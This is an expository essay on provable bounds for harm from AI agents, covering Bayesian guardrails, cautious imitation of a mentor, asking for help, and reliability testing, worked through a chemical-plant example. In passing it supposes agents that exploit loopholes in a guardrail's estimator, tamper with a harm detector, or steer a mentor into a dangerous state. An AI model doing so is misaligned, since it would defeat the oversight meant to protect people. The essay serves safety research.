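Averaging over theories can hide a danger that only one of them predicts. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right. A majority vote goes wrong if that person is outvoted. Listening to the most pessimistic member is safe, but may be needlessly cautious if that member's theory fits the data badly. The paper's method therefore uses the most pessimistic of the theories that are still plausible.

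It depends on the true theory staying plausible. Let v_t be the true theory's *posterior weight*, meaning its weight after t observations, and consider its inverse, 1/v_t. Bayes' rule multiplies the true theory's weight by P_true(z) / P_mix(z) when the agent observes z, so it multiplies the inverse by P_mix(z) / P_true(z). Averaging over what the agent may see next, with the true probabilities, gives

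E[1/v_(t+1)] = (1/v_t) · (the sum over z of P_true(z) · P_mix(z) / P_true(z)) ≤ 1/v_t

because P_true(z) cancels and the mixture's probabilities add up to at most 1 over the outcomes that can really happen. The inverse weight is therefore a supermartingale.

For example, suppose the true theory has a weight of 50% and puts the chance of an alarm at 20%, while a false theory has the other 50% and puts that chance at 60%. If the alarm sounds, the true theory's weight falls to 25% and its inverse rises from 2 to 4. If it doesn't, the weight rises to 67% and the inverse falls to 1.5. The average inverse is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1.5, which is again 2.

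Ville's inequality limits how far bad luck can go:

P(v_t ever falls to δ · w or below) ≤ δ

If the true theory starts with a weight of 1% and δ is 0.5%, then with probability at least 99.5% its weight always stays above 0.005%. The observations don't have to be independent, and the agent's actions may influence them.

Bengio and colleagues show that this limit can't be improved much in general. In their example, the first observation has probability δ under the true theory and is certain under a false one, and both theories make the same forecasts after that. So with probability δ, the true theory loses most of its weight at the start and never recovers it.

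The next step is to choose a cutoff α below δ · w. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior weight and keep each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is in this plausible set at every step, and then

true probability of harm ≤ the highest probability of harm under any theory in the plausible set

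This holds for all steps and all possible actions at once. A proposer can therefore search through any number of actions without finding one whose true risk exceeds the bound, unless the true theory drops out, which happens with probability at most δ over the whole run. The allowance for model uncertainty no longer depends on the number of steps or candidate actions.

#### Choosing the cutoff without knowing the weight of the truth

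To choose α, the engineers need a lower limit on the true theory's prior weight, even though they don't know which theory is true. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) uses the same supermartingale without needing this limit. It keeps a set of theories, and each theory stays in the set for as long as its posterior weight is more than δ times its prior weight. The true theory stays in the set throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ, for any positive prior weight.

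In one of their simulations, an urn contains 650 green and 350 red balls. After 61 draws, the method showed with 95% confidence that most were green, and the guarantee would have held even with a check after every draw. A bad prior widened the set of plausible answers but did not invalidate it. *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* (2020) reports the same for unknown curves, so the approach also suits quantities that vary continuously.

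A wider set can be a serious problem for a safety check, though. A far-fetched theory that predicts disaster tomorrow may have started with a weight of 10⁻³⁰, but if it has predicted the past as well as the others, its weight hasn't fallen and it stays in the set. Bengio and colleagues' cutoff removes it, but they have to assume that the true theory didn't start with an equally small weight.

### The accepted risks still add up

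Bengio and colleagues use their bound in a guardrail that rejects an action if the worst plausible theory puts its risk above a threshold C. A run can then fail in two ways. The true theory may drop out of the plausible set, which has probability at most δ. Otherwise, every accepted action has a true risk of at most C. By the union bound,

R_T ≤ δ + TC

Uncertainty about the theory adds δ to the bound only once, but the total accepted risk still grows with T. If the plant's owners reserve half of their 1% for each term, C has to be 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. In the analysis of model error, the same figure was the largest error allowed in any forecast. Here the theories can differ widely in the temperatures and pressures they predict, as long as the risk of the chosen action is below C under every plausible theory.

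Bengio and colleagues calculate that if every action carries a 10% risk of death, the chance of dying within 25 steps is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. With C = 10% and T = 25, the bound δ + TC is above 2.5, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

The verifier can do better by keeping a running total of risk, adding for each accepted action the highest risk that any plausible theory assigns to it. If this total must stay within a budget Δ that also covers the backup policy, the overall risk is at most δ + Δ. The budget can last longer if the verifier keeps a separate total for each theory and rejects any action that would push the total for a still-plausible theory over Δ. Suppose one theory assigns a one-in-a-million risk to using the east valve and none to using the west valve, and the other theory assigns the reverse. If the agent alternates between the valves, a single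 total grows by one in a million at every step, but each separate total grows by that amount only every second step, so the budget lasts twice as long.

*CIVeX* (2026), a verifier for language-model agents that do jobs such as restarting services and changing databases, also requires agreement among theories, which here are diagrams of what causes what. It executes an action only if the action appears beneficial under every candidate diagram, even after an allowance for statistical error. If the true diagram is among the candidates and some further assumptions hold, the probability that it executes a harmful action is at most α, where α is now an error rate chosen in advance. This rate doesn't have to be divided among the diagrams, because failing under any one of them is enough to block an action.

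However, the limit applies to each decision, so it adds up over a run as C does. It also limits the chance that an action is both executed and harmful, rather than the share of executed actions that are harmful. If *CIVeX* executes only 2% of the proposals it receives, a 1% limit would allow half of the executed actions to be harmful.

#### LawZero's guardrail

Bengio has continued this work at LawZero, a non-profit founded in 2025. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that predicts the consequences of actions but has no goals of its own. It could check every action another AI proposes and block those that are too risky. The proposal leaves open whether such a filter would guarantee safety, especially against an AI that hides its goals.

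In their formal safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) distinguish a limit on each answer the system releases from a limit on the whole deployment. Both limits cap the increase in the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the odds that harm occurs) compared with releasing nothing. They acknowledge that many answers within the per-answer limit could together exceed the deployment limit, so someone has to check or assume that the deployment limit holds. They suggest dividing that limit among the answers or keeping an online risk budget, but leave thresholds that change during the run to future work.

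A small limit on each answer could allow a large total increase in risk. Suppose the background risk is one in a million, each answer may raise the log-odds by 0.01, and the increases add up. One answer then raises the risk by only 1% of its previous value, but 1,000 answers can raise the log-odds by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and brings the risk to 2.2%.

The main theorem in the safety case instead concerns how likely training is to produce a predictor that is dangerous even behind the guardrail. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely for harms that require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical exchanges with each of 100 users for the harm to occur. If each misjudgment had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They use this figure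 only to give a sense of scale, since one predictor's errors may well share a cause.

This argument doesn't help much where a single misjudgment can cause a disaster, such as an explosion at a chemical plant. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise excludes one-off honest mistakes from the safety case, along with misuse and the safety of larger agents built on the predictor. The guarantee also assumes that releasing nothing is the cautious choice, which may be false for a reactor that is already overheating.

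### The exploding bandit

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine that can blow up. The machine has ten arms, and the agent knows ten yes-or-no features of each. A list hidden from the agent determines which features add to an arm's average payout, and individual payouts vary randomly around that average. Each of the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible lists is one of the agent's theories. The agent starts by weighting the theories equally and updates the weights after each pull.

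If a payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the best arm's average payout in a typical episode, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. Pulling an arm whose average payout equals the threshold causes an explosion half the time. The episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejects every arm.

The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, using several values of the rejection threshold C:

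| Harm probability used by the guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| The true one, which a real guardrail wouldn't know | Almost no deaths when C was small enough, many at C = 0.1 |
| The average over all theories, by posterior weight | No deaths at small C, frequent deaths at larger C, generally less reward than with the true probability |
| The one under the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and harm probability | Very cautious, much like the worst plausible theory with a low α |
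| The highest one under any plausible theory | Strongly dependent on α |

The guardrail in the first row has no uncertainty about the theory, so better learning can't make it safer. The agent still often died at C = 0.1, because the accepted risks added up.

The third rule comes from a separate theorem, which assumes that observations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Once there is enough data, the chosen theory never underestimates the harm, but the theorem gives no way to tell how much data is enough. The bandit also violates the theorem's assumptions, because the agent's choice of arms changes as it learns.

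When α was close to 1, the worst-plausible-theory guardrail had few theories in its plausible set, so it rarely rejected an arm and deaths were frequent. Taking more risk brought more reward up to a point, but with C at 0.1 and a high α, the agent often died too early to collect it. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every arm, so both deaths and rewards were low. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like the guardrail that used the average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse.

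In this experiment, the true theory's prior weight is 1/1,024. For the theorem to hold with 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 1/20,000, which is in the very cautious range. If α is above 1/1,024, the theorem guarantees nothing.

In a separate test without rejections or deaths, the guardrail's figure for larger α was at or above the true risk far more often than the theorem required, mostly because of the safer arms. For arms with a true explosion risk of 50%, a large α usually gave a figure that was too low. An agent that seeks high payouts is drawn to those arms, so the overall success rate would be a poor guide to its safety.

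### What the guarantee assumes

The bandit is a favorable case because the true theory is always on the list and a computer can update all 1,024 weights exactly. For a chemical plant, the list might not include the true theory, and a computer could not update the weights exactly.

#### The truth is on the list

If the true theory has no prior weight, the bound from dominance divides by zero and the argument about posterior weights doesn't apply. More data doesn't necessarily help. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and an agent that considers only two theories, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. The agent becomes almost certain of one false theory, later of the other, and keeps switching forever.

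*Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) describes a more general failure. When the truth may lie outside the set of theories, some other method can predict as well as the best theory in the set, while every Bayesian mixture of those theories does worse by a large constant.

A theory that is only nearly right brings back the growing error. If the best theory on the list has prior weight w and its forecasts are always within ε of the truth in total variation, the bounds combine to

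P_true(τ ≤ T) ≤ P_mix(τ ≤ T) / w + Tε

The engineers can reduce ε by using a finer grid of theories, but then each theory gets a smaller weight. If every theory on the list omits the corroded valve seat, a finer grid doesn't reduce ε.

#### A computer can find the worst theory

*Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* uses toy settings in its experiments so that the Bayesian calculations can be exact. For realistic problems, Bengio hopes to train neural networks to estimate the weights. He stresses that these estimates can approach the correct Bayesian answer as computing power grows, without unlimited data. More computing power could therefore make the guardrail safer, but the guarantee for a particular network requires a bound on its current error.

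Finding the worst plausible theory is even harder. One plausible theory under which an action is dangerous is enough to reject it, but accepting the action requires ruling out all such theories. If the search misses one, the guardrail underestimates the risk. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues consider the plausible set much harder to approximate than the weights, and they list as an open problem the possibility that an agent might learn to exploit loopholes in the estimator.

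#### The records of harm are right

Suppose a detector at the plant records toxic leaks. Under the true theory, the "harm" signal means a leak has occurred, while under a rival theory it means the detector has recorded one. While the detector works, the two theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative weights. If the detector fails and misses a leak, the data favor the rival, and the true theory may lose most of its weight.

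Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose acting before the first failure. If α is low enough, both theories are very likely to be in the plausible set until then. If the true theory also counts tampering with the detector as harm, the guardrail can block the first tampering attempt. After a successful attempt it may be too late, because the agent would be learning from false records.

#### Caution leaves something to do

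A guardrail that rejects everything satisfies the bound but is useless. More data doesn't necessarily make a guardrail less cautious. For example, a theory might match the truth except for predicting that opening the drain valve next Tuesday will blow up the plant, and no observation before Tuesday would count against it.

With a cutoff of one in 20,000, such a rival can stay in the plausible set even when the true theory has nearly all the weight, as long as the rival's prior weight was at least about 1/20,000 of the true theory's. If each additional bit of description halves the prior weight, the set can include rivals whose exceptions take up to 14 bits to describe. The engineers could raise α to exclude more of these rivals, but they would then have to assume a higher prior weight for the truth or accept a larger δ.

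The agent can't test the rival hypothesis, because the guardrail blocks the one action that would refute it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behavior. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) considers an agent that returns control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes acting risky. The paper proves that the agent's own optimizing policy never triggers a given event with a simple description before a mentor has done so.

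## Asking for help to keep the total risk small

A guardrail that allows up to a fixed risk at every step can't keep the total small over a long run. An agent that can hand decisions to a trusted person can instead act alone where it is confident of doing what that person would do, and ask everywhere else. As it learns, it needs to ask less often, and the risk it adds can shrink fast enough for the total to stay small. Several theorems show when this works. All of them compare the agent with the person it asks, called the *mentor* or *demonstrator*.

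### Copying a demonstrator cautiously

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe a program that learns to imitate a demonstrator during a single run. It starts with a list of weighted models of how the demonstrator behaves. At each step, it does the following:

1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the demonstrator picked.
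2. It keeps only the plausible models, by the rule with a cutoff α that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues later used in their guardrail.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept model gives, and takes the action with that probability.
4. If the models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, θ_t, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

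Suppose the imitator has kept three models of how the chemical plant's operators set the feed valve:

| | Hold steady | Open slightly | Open wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| Model B | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Model C | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Lowest | 60% | 15% | 0% |

The lowest figures add up to 75%, so the imitator asks for help the remaining 25% of the time. If model A is correct, the valve opens wide only when the imitator asks and the operator chooses that setting, which happens 0.25% of the time. With the operators in charge, the valve would open wide 1% of the time.

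The imitator could instead use the average over the models. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains why that would be less safe. In a situation unlike any before, the average must give some probability to actions that the operators would never take, because the data haven't ruled them out. An agent that seeks reward while staying close to the average can then make those actions much more likely. More training data hardly helps, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring. If the imitator uses the lowest probability that any kept model gives each action, it won't take an action without asking for help when even one of those models gives that action zero probability.

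#### What the imitator can cause

Let w be the prior weight of the correct model. With probability at least 1 − α/w, this model stays among those kept for the whole run, by the argument about posterior weights given earlier. While it does, the lowest probability of an action can't exceed the demonstrator's own probability, π_d(a). Adding the cases in which the imitator asks gives

P(action a at step t) ≤ (1 + θ_t) · π_d(a)

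If the demonstrator would never take an action, the right-hand side is zero. So an event that the demonstrator could never cause has a probability of at most α/w, no matter how long the run is. If w is 1% and α is 0.005%, this bound is 0.5%.

The guarantee is much weaker for events that the demonstrator might cause, because the factors 1 + θ_t multiply over the run. Let q be the event's probability over T steps with the demonstrator in charge, and p its probability with the imitator in charge and the correct model still kept. The proof gives

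p · exp(−(T² · s / p)^(1/3)) ≤ q

where s = A · (24/w + 12) / α³ and A is the number of possible actions. With ten valve settings and the same w and α, s is about 1.9 × 10¹⁷. To guarantee that p is at most 0.5% over the plant's 365,000 steps, q would have to be a decimal with about 7.5 billion zeros after the point. In practice the theorem protects against things the operators never do, and not against accidents they merely have rarely.

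The same constant limits how often the imitator asks:

E[θ_1³ + θ_2³ + …] ≤ s

An infinite sum of cubes can stay finite only if θ_t tends to shrink, so the imitator asks for help less and less often, though it may never stop. The limit on the sum is useless for predicting how often the imitator will ask, because it would allow a request at every step for 530 billion years.

Actual behavior can be far better. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agency employee who chooses the kind of restaurant to recommend to three fussy clients. A client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million models of the employee, including the correct one, which made this a favorable case. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit.

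#### Why it needs no resets

Earlier theory on imitation learning assumed that a program practises in repeated episodes, so it can start again after a failure. That isn't possible when the failure is permanent, such as an explosion that destroys an industrial plant. Practice in a simulator helps only if the simulator is accurate enough, and Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sales representative whose clients are too varied to simulate.

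The imitator avoids the problem by asking for help before it acts, in the situations that arise in its own run. It never has to make a mistake to learn from it, or return to an earlier situation to try something else. It has no separate training period after which conditions might change. The bounds apply from the first step, when the imitator has learned nothing yet and asks most often.

The bounds on events require that the plant and the operators respond the same way regardless of who chose the earlier actions. This condition could easily fail, because an operator who has run the reactor all morning may know things about it that an operator answering an isolated question doesn't.

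### Agents that pursue goals of their own

An imitator does at best about as well as its demonstrator. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study an agent that seeks reward and may do better than its mentor. The agent considers the most probable world models that together cover a fraction β of its belief, and chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. It defers to the mentor if every policy is worthless in the worst case, and sometimes when the mentor seems likely to do much better.

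Take any event that has never happened, such as an explosion. If the agent's list of models is broad enough, one of them matches the true world until that event and then pays no reward ever again. As with the rival theory about the drain valve, no past observation counts against this model. While the model is in the set, causing the event looks worthless, so the agent does something else or defers. If w is the true model's prior weight and c is the rival's weight as a fraction of it, then

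P(the agent is ever the first to cause the event) ≤ (1 − β) / (c · w)

The limit covers the agent's whole lifetime. If w is 1% and c is one in 1,000, a limit of 0.5% requires β to be 99.999995%.

Nobody has to describe the event in advance, and the mentor doesn't have to recognize the danger as long as the mentor's own habits avoid it. This is an advantage over a supervisor who blocks the agent's bad actions, since that supervisor has to notice them in time.

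*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* has a simpler design with the same aim. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also assigns some probability to a reward of −L. That probability rises in novel situations, and a mentor takes over when the expected value falls to −1 or below. To cover an event that takes K bits to describe, L must be at least 2^K times an unknown constant. The limit on the number of these safety handovers grows in proportion to L. If we ignore the constant, the limit is 4.8 billion handovers for a 20-bit event, a true model with a weight of 1% and a discount of 0.1% per step. The plant would need about 13,000 years to run that many steps. The paper acknowledges that no computer can run the agent exactly and that the agent avoids harmless novelties as well as dangerous ones.

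Neither guarantee prevents the agent from leading the mentor into trouble. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, in a world where heads gives twice as much reward as tails. The agent learns to favor heads. An observer of all the choices is unlikely ever to become 99% sure that they favor heads if the mentor acts alone, but is certain to eventually if the agent acts too. A sufficiently pessimistic agent almost never makes the choice that brings the observer to 99%, so the mentor usually makes it. An agent at the plant could likewise create a combination of conditions that no operator would have created, then hand control to an operator whose usual next move sets off the explosion.

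### Maximizing the chance of getting through the whole run

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, take the probability of surviving the whole run as the objective. Let g_t be the chance that the agent's action avoids catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before, and m_t the chance for the mentor's action in the same situation. By the chain rule, the chance of getting through the run is the product of these figures. The agent's *regret* is how much lower its product is than the mentor's:

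regret = m_1 · m_2 · … · m_T − g_1 · g_2 · … · g_T

The agent never observes these chances. It learns only by asking what the mentor would do.

Most theory of learning from experience aims for a weaker guarantee, that the average loss per step goes to zero as the run gets longer. That is enough if the agent can make up for its mistakes, but it can be worthless when failures are irreversible. Suppose an agent's risk of irreversible failure at each step is 1/√T, where T is the number of steps in the run. Over 10,000 steps, the risk is 1% per step and the chance of survival is about e^(−100). Over a million steps, the risk is only 0.1% per step, but the chance of survival is about e^(−1000). Because the average can go to zero while failure becomes more certain, Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to go to zero.

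#### When the agent must keep asking

The agent can learn about situations it hasn't asked about only if it assumes that similar situations call for similar actions. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that copying the mentor's action from a situation at distance d adds at most L · d to the risk, for some constant L.

Asking for help isn't enough by itself to keep the total risk small. "Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that if the share of steps in which an agent asks shrinks toward zero, then in the worst case its regret approaches 1 as the run gets longer. This means that the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe where the mentor would have been perfectly safe.

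The proof constructs a world with too many separate things to learn. Suppose the plant's temperature is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 at each step. Divide that range into 30,000 equal bands, and let a coin toss decide which of two valve settings is safe in each band. An answer about one band gives no information about the others. Local generalization limits how dangerous the wrong setting can be, because the risk must fall to zero at the edges of each band. With L = 1, the wrong setting's average risk is one in 120,000.

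An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps leaves at least 29,000 bands unexplored. It has to guess in nearly 97% of steps and guesses wrong in about half of those, so it makes roughly 483,000 wrong choices. Its chance of a catastrophe is about 98%.

The number of bands has to be well above the number of questions, so that the agent mostly guesses, and well below the number of steps, so that its errors add up. With a million bands, each wrong choice would add so little risk that the total would be only about 12%. If the share of steps with questions shrinks as runs get longer, some number of bands will always meet both conditions.

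#### When it can stop asking so often

However, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose total regret and rate of asking both go to zero as the horizon grows if the mentor follows a policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn. For example, the agent may know that the mentor's policy is "open the relief valve above a certain temperature" and have to learn only the temperature. A class is simple enough if it has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, or if it has a finite *VC dimension* and situations aren't too concentrated in a few places. Both dimensions measure how many different patterns of behavior the class can produce.

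The algorithm occasionally asks the mentor for help at random times and shifts weight towards the candidate policies that agree with the answers, which limits the number of wrong actions. Before it acts on a policy's suggestion, it also checks whether the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar enough situation, and asks for help if not. By local generalization, this check limits the harm any one wrong action can do.

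### Risk and questions over a long run

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the approach and give rates that are easy to calculate. Suppose one measurement between 0 and 1, such as temperature, describes the situation, and L is 1. The agent asks about T^(3/4) questions and treats a situation as familiar if it is within T^(−1/2) of a relevant earlier question. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are as follows:

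| Steps (T) | Questions | Wrong actions | Extra risk from each | Total extra risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 (10% of steps) | 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 million | 1 million (1%) | 100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 trillion | 1 billion (0.1%) | 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

The number of wrong actions grows with the length of the run, but the harm from each one falls faster. But for the simplest policy classes, the logarithms would multiply the total by between 7 and 21 in these three rows.

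For the plant's 365,000 steps, the same formulas give about 14,900 questions, or 41 a day, and an extra risk of about 4%. The owners can lower the risk by requiring closer matches. A threshold of one in 10,000 would reduce it to about 0.25%, but would lead to up to 10,000 more questions over the year.

The total in the last column falls as the chosen horizon gets longer because an agent that expects to run for longer uses a stricter threshold from the first step. During any one run, the accumulated risk can only grow. For a run with no fixed end, the agent could work through a series of horizons, each twice as long as the last. The extra risks then add up to a finite total, about 6.3 times the first term. If the first horizon is 100 million steps, the total stays below about 6.3% however long the run lasts, again leaving out the logarithms.

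#### Comparing two separate runs

The regret defined above compares the agent with the mentor in situations the agent has created. If the agent steers the plant into a state where even the mentor has a 10% chance of an explosion, that 10% counts equally for both, and the agent's regret is zero.

The 2025 paper closes this gap. It compares the agent's run with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting point, in a world that may contain irreversible states. It assumes that copying the mentor's action from a situation at distance d changes the probabilities of the next state by at most L · d. Each wrong action then moves the agent's future only slightly away from the mentor's. Replacing the mentor with the agent one step at a time, as in the comparison of model and world, shows that their chances of an explosion differ by at most the total in the table.

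Plaut and colleagues state their main theorem for reward, which the agent collects at every step. The loss in reward can be about T times larger, where T is the number of steps, because an agent that falls into a trap early may lose all later reward. Over 100 million steps, the loss is about 1% of the highest possible reward. As T grows, the total loss keeps growing, but the loss per step goes to zero.

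### What the mentor and the world have to be like

The agent has to recognize unfamiliar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that it measures similarity perfectly, and they acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is a major open problem. If a corroded valve seat doesn't show up in the sensor readings, the agent will copy an old answer without asking for help.

More measurements make such gaps less likely but also make every situation less familiar. With n measurements, both the share of steps with questions and the total extra risk fall only as T^(−1/(2n+2)). For ten sensors and a year at the plant, each figure is about 56%. Plaut and colleagues suggest that earlier data could considerably reduce the number of questions, and a plant with decades of operating records would have such data.

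The mentor also has to be available. If answering a question takes ten minutes, 41 questions a day take nearly seven hours. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that having a human supervise every AI system may become impractical as the number of systems grows. They study an agent that can't ask for help but can decline to act, without penalty or risk. The agent does well if situations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution and it expands cautiously from the situations it knows to new ones.

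If every situation is very different from familiar ones, no such agent can succeed. Liaw and Plaut compare two worlds that look the same until the agent acts. In one, each action earns a reward of 1. In the other, the first action causes a loss proportional to the length of the run. An agent that never acts learns nothing and gives up all the reward in the first world, but acting even once risks the loss in the second.

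Even an available mentor may answer too slowly. In all the models with a mentor, the answer arrives before the agent has to act. A real reactor keeps running while the agent waits, so the agent would have to follow its backup policy until somebody replies. If each wait carried a one-in-a-million chance of an explosion, 14,900 questions would add about 1.5 percentage points to the total risk, which is more than the owners' whole risk budget.

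Finally, the mentor has to be safe. If the comparison is between two separate runs, then

R_T(agent) ≤ R_T(mentor) + extra risk

and learning reduces only the second term. The mentor's own risk adds up over the steps like anybody else's. Operators with a 0.5% chance of causing an explosion in a year have a 9.5% chance over 20 years, and an agent that copies them perfectly has the same. If the mentor is certain to fail in the end, a regret of zero is no achievement. Plaut and colleagues suggest that where no nearly always safe mentor exists, it may be better not to use the AI system at all. To get from these theorems to a limit of 1%, the owners would first have to establish the failure rate of their own operators.

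## How low a failure rate testing can show, and what AI agents achieve

The most direct way to estimate the operators' failure rate is to watch them for a long time and count the explosions. Engineers can estimate an agent's per-step risk the same way when nobody can prove a bound on it. But measuring the rate of a rare failure takes a huge number of trials, and even a long record without failures supports only a modest claim about how low the rate is.

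### The rule of three

Suppose a component fails with probability p at each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. To get an upper limit on p with 95% confidence, an engineer finds the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

By the *rule of three*, if a system completes n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. If the rate were any higher, a clean record of this length would have less than a 5% chance. After 1,000 clean trials, for example, the bound is about 0.3%.

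To keep the chemical plant's risk of an explosion below 1% a year, with the risk divided equally among the steps, each step's risk must be at most 2.7 × 10⁻⁸. Showing this by testing takes about 110 million steps without an explosion, which is 300 years at 1,000 steps a day, or one year at each of 300 identical plants. If one explosion happened during the test, the total needed would rise to about 470 years. Operators who have worked for 20 years without an explosion have shown only that their risk is at most about 14% a year.

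Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% makes the test a little more than twice as long, but lowering the limit on the failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many trials.

Test conditions also have to match the conditions of use. Although a clean record is good evidence against a risk that is always present, it is weak evidence against one that appears only during a power cut. An engineer who restarts the count after each failure will eventually get a clean record by luck, so the test has to account for repeated attempts, as the always-valid tests described earlier do.

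### What a clean record predicts

The owners may be more interested in the chance that the plant survives another year than in an upper limit on p. Bayesian reasoning gives such a figure, but it requires a prior. Suppose every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the first trial. Averaged over these values, the probability of n clean steps is

∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1 / (n + 1)

and the probability of n + T clean steps is 1 / (n + T + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives

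P(T more clean steps, given n clean steps) = (n + 1) / (n + T + 1)

Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that software that has run for some period without failure has only about a 50% chance of getting through another period of the same length. After a million steps without a failure, for example, the next step has about a one-in-a-million chance of failing, but the chance of another million steps without a failure is only about 50%.

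By this estimate, the plant needs 99 clean years before the predicted risk for the next year falls to 1%. The rule of three requires 300 because it also allows for the possibility that the record was clean by luck. As the clean record grows, the predicted risk per step falls only in proportion to 1/n, so these risks add up to infinity over an endless run of steps, and the predicted chance of never failing is zero.

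The uniform prior is very pessimistic for a well-designed plant, because it starts with a probability of only 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ that the plant meets its limit. Later work on *conservative Bayesian* methods, such as Strigini and Povyakalo's *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013), lets engineers use other evidence without specifying a whole prior. Engineers state one belief, such as a 90% probability that the system can't fail, and assume the worst about the remaining 10%.

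The worst case is a system dangerous enough to fail soon but safe enough to have survived so far. If we are 90% sure before testing that an explosion is impossible, the risk of one in the next year is at most 2.6% after one clean year and 0.87% after four. Four years is far fewer than 99, but the 90% has to come from a proof or a review of the design, not the test.

"Impossible" is also too strong for a chemical plant. If the engineers believe only that the risk is at most one in a billion per step, the bound for the year rises by about 0.04 percentage points. That belief is still far stronger than anything they could have learned by testing.

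### Looking for a shortcut

Engineers of aircraft software faced this problem decades ago. For a failure that could destroy the plane, a typical limit is a one-in-a-billion chance per hour of flight. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this limit would take about 340,000 years of operation without a failure. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical testing can't establish rates this low.

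Combining two safety systems can greatly reduce the testing needed if the engineers can assume that the systems fail independently. If each misses one dangerous event in 6,000, both would then miss about one in 36 million. That rate would meet the plant's limit even if every step posed such a danger, and about 18,000 tests of each system without a failure would be enough to show it. To confirm the combined rate directly, without assuming independence, the engineers would again need about 110 million tests. Butler and Finelli made this objection to proposals that relied on several separately written versions of the same program.

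In an exchange on self-modifying AI, Yudkowsky asked Steinhardt what statistical method could bound a failure probability at 10⁻¹⁰⁰ without 10¹⁰⁰ trials. Steinhardt replied that it depended on the kind of guarantee. He could show with that much confidence that two averages differed by at most 0.01, without 10¹⁰⁰ samples.

Steinhardt was right about averages. About 1.2 million independent measurements on a scale from 0 to 1 are enough to estimate an average to within 0.01, with at most a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of missing by more. But that probability measures confidence in the estimate, not how often a system fails. At the same confidence, 1.2 million trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about one in 5,000.

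Yudkowsky allowed one mathematical exception. If a theorem guarantees that any faulty object has at least a 50% chance of failing each independent check, then a faulty object has less than a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of passing 333 checks in a row. Computers use randomized tests of this kind to identify large prime numbers. The method depends on that guarantee, and no known theorem provides one for dangerous valve settings.

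Steinhardt thought it unimaginative to assume that there was no statistical structure to exploit. He argued that if a problem had no such structure at all, nobody could prove anything about it either. Yudkowsky was willing to accept any statistical method whose assumptions were true, but expected the assumptions to be the main difficulty.

### How AI agents do on long tasks

Published failure rates for AI agents are many orders of magnitude above these limits. Most measure *task failure*, where the agent doesn't do the job it was given. A *safety failure* is an action the agent must not take, whether or not it finishes the job. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* notes that people can often retry a failed task, but breaking a safety rule may cause harm that no later success can undo.

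Retrying makes an agent more likely to complete a task, but also more likely to cause an accident. If an agent completes a task half the time, ten independent attempts give it a 99.9% chance of at least one success. If each attempt also carries a 0.1% risk of an explosion, ten attempts raise that risk to about 1%.

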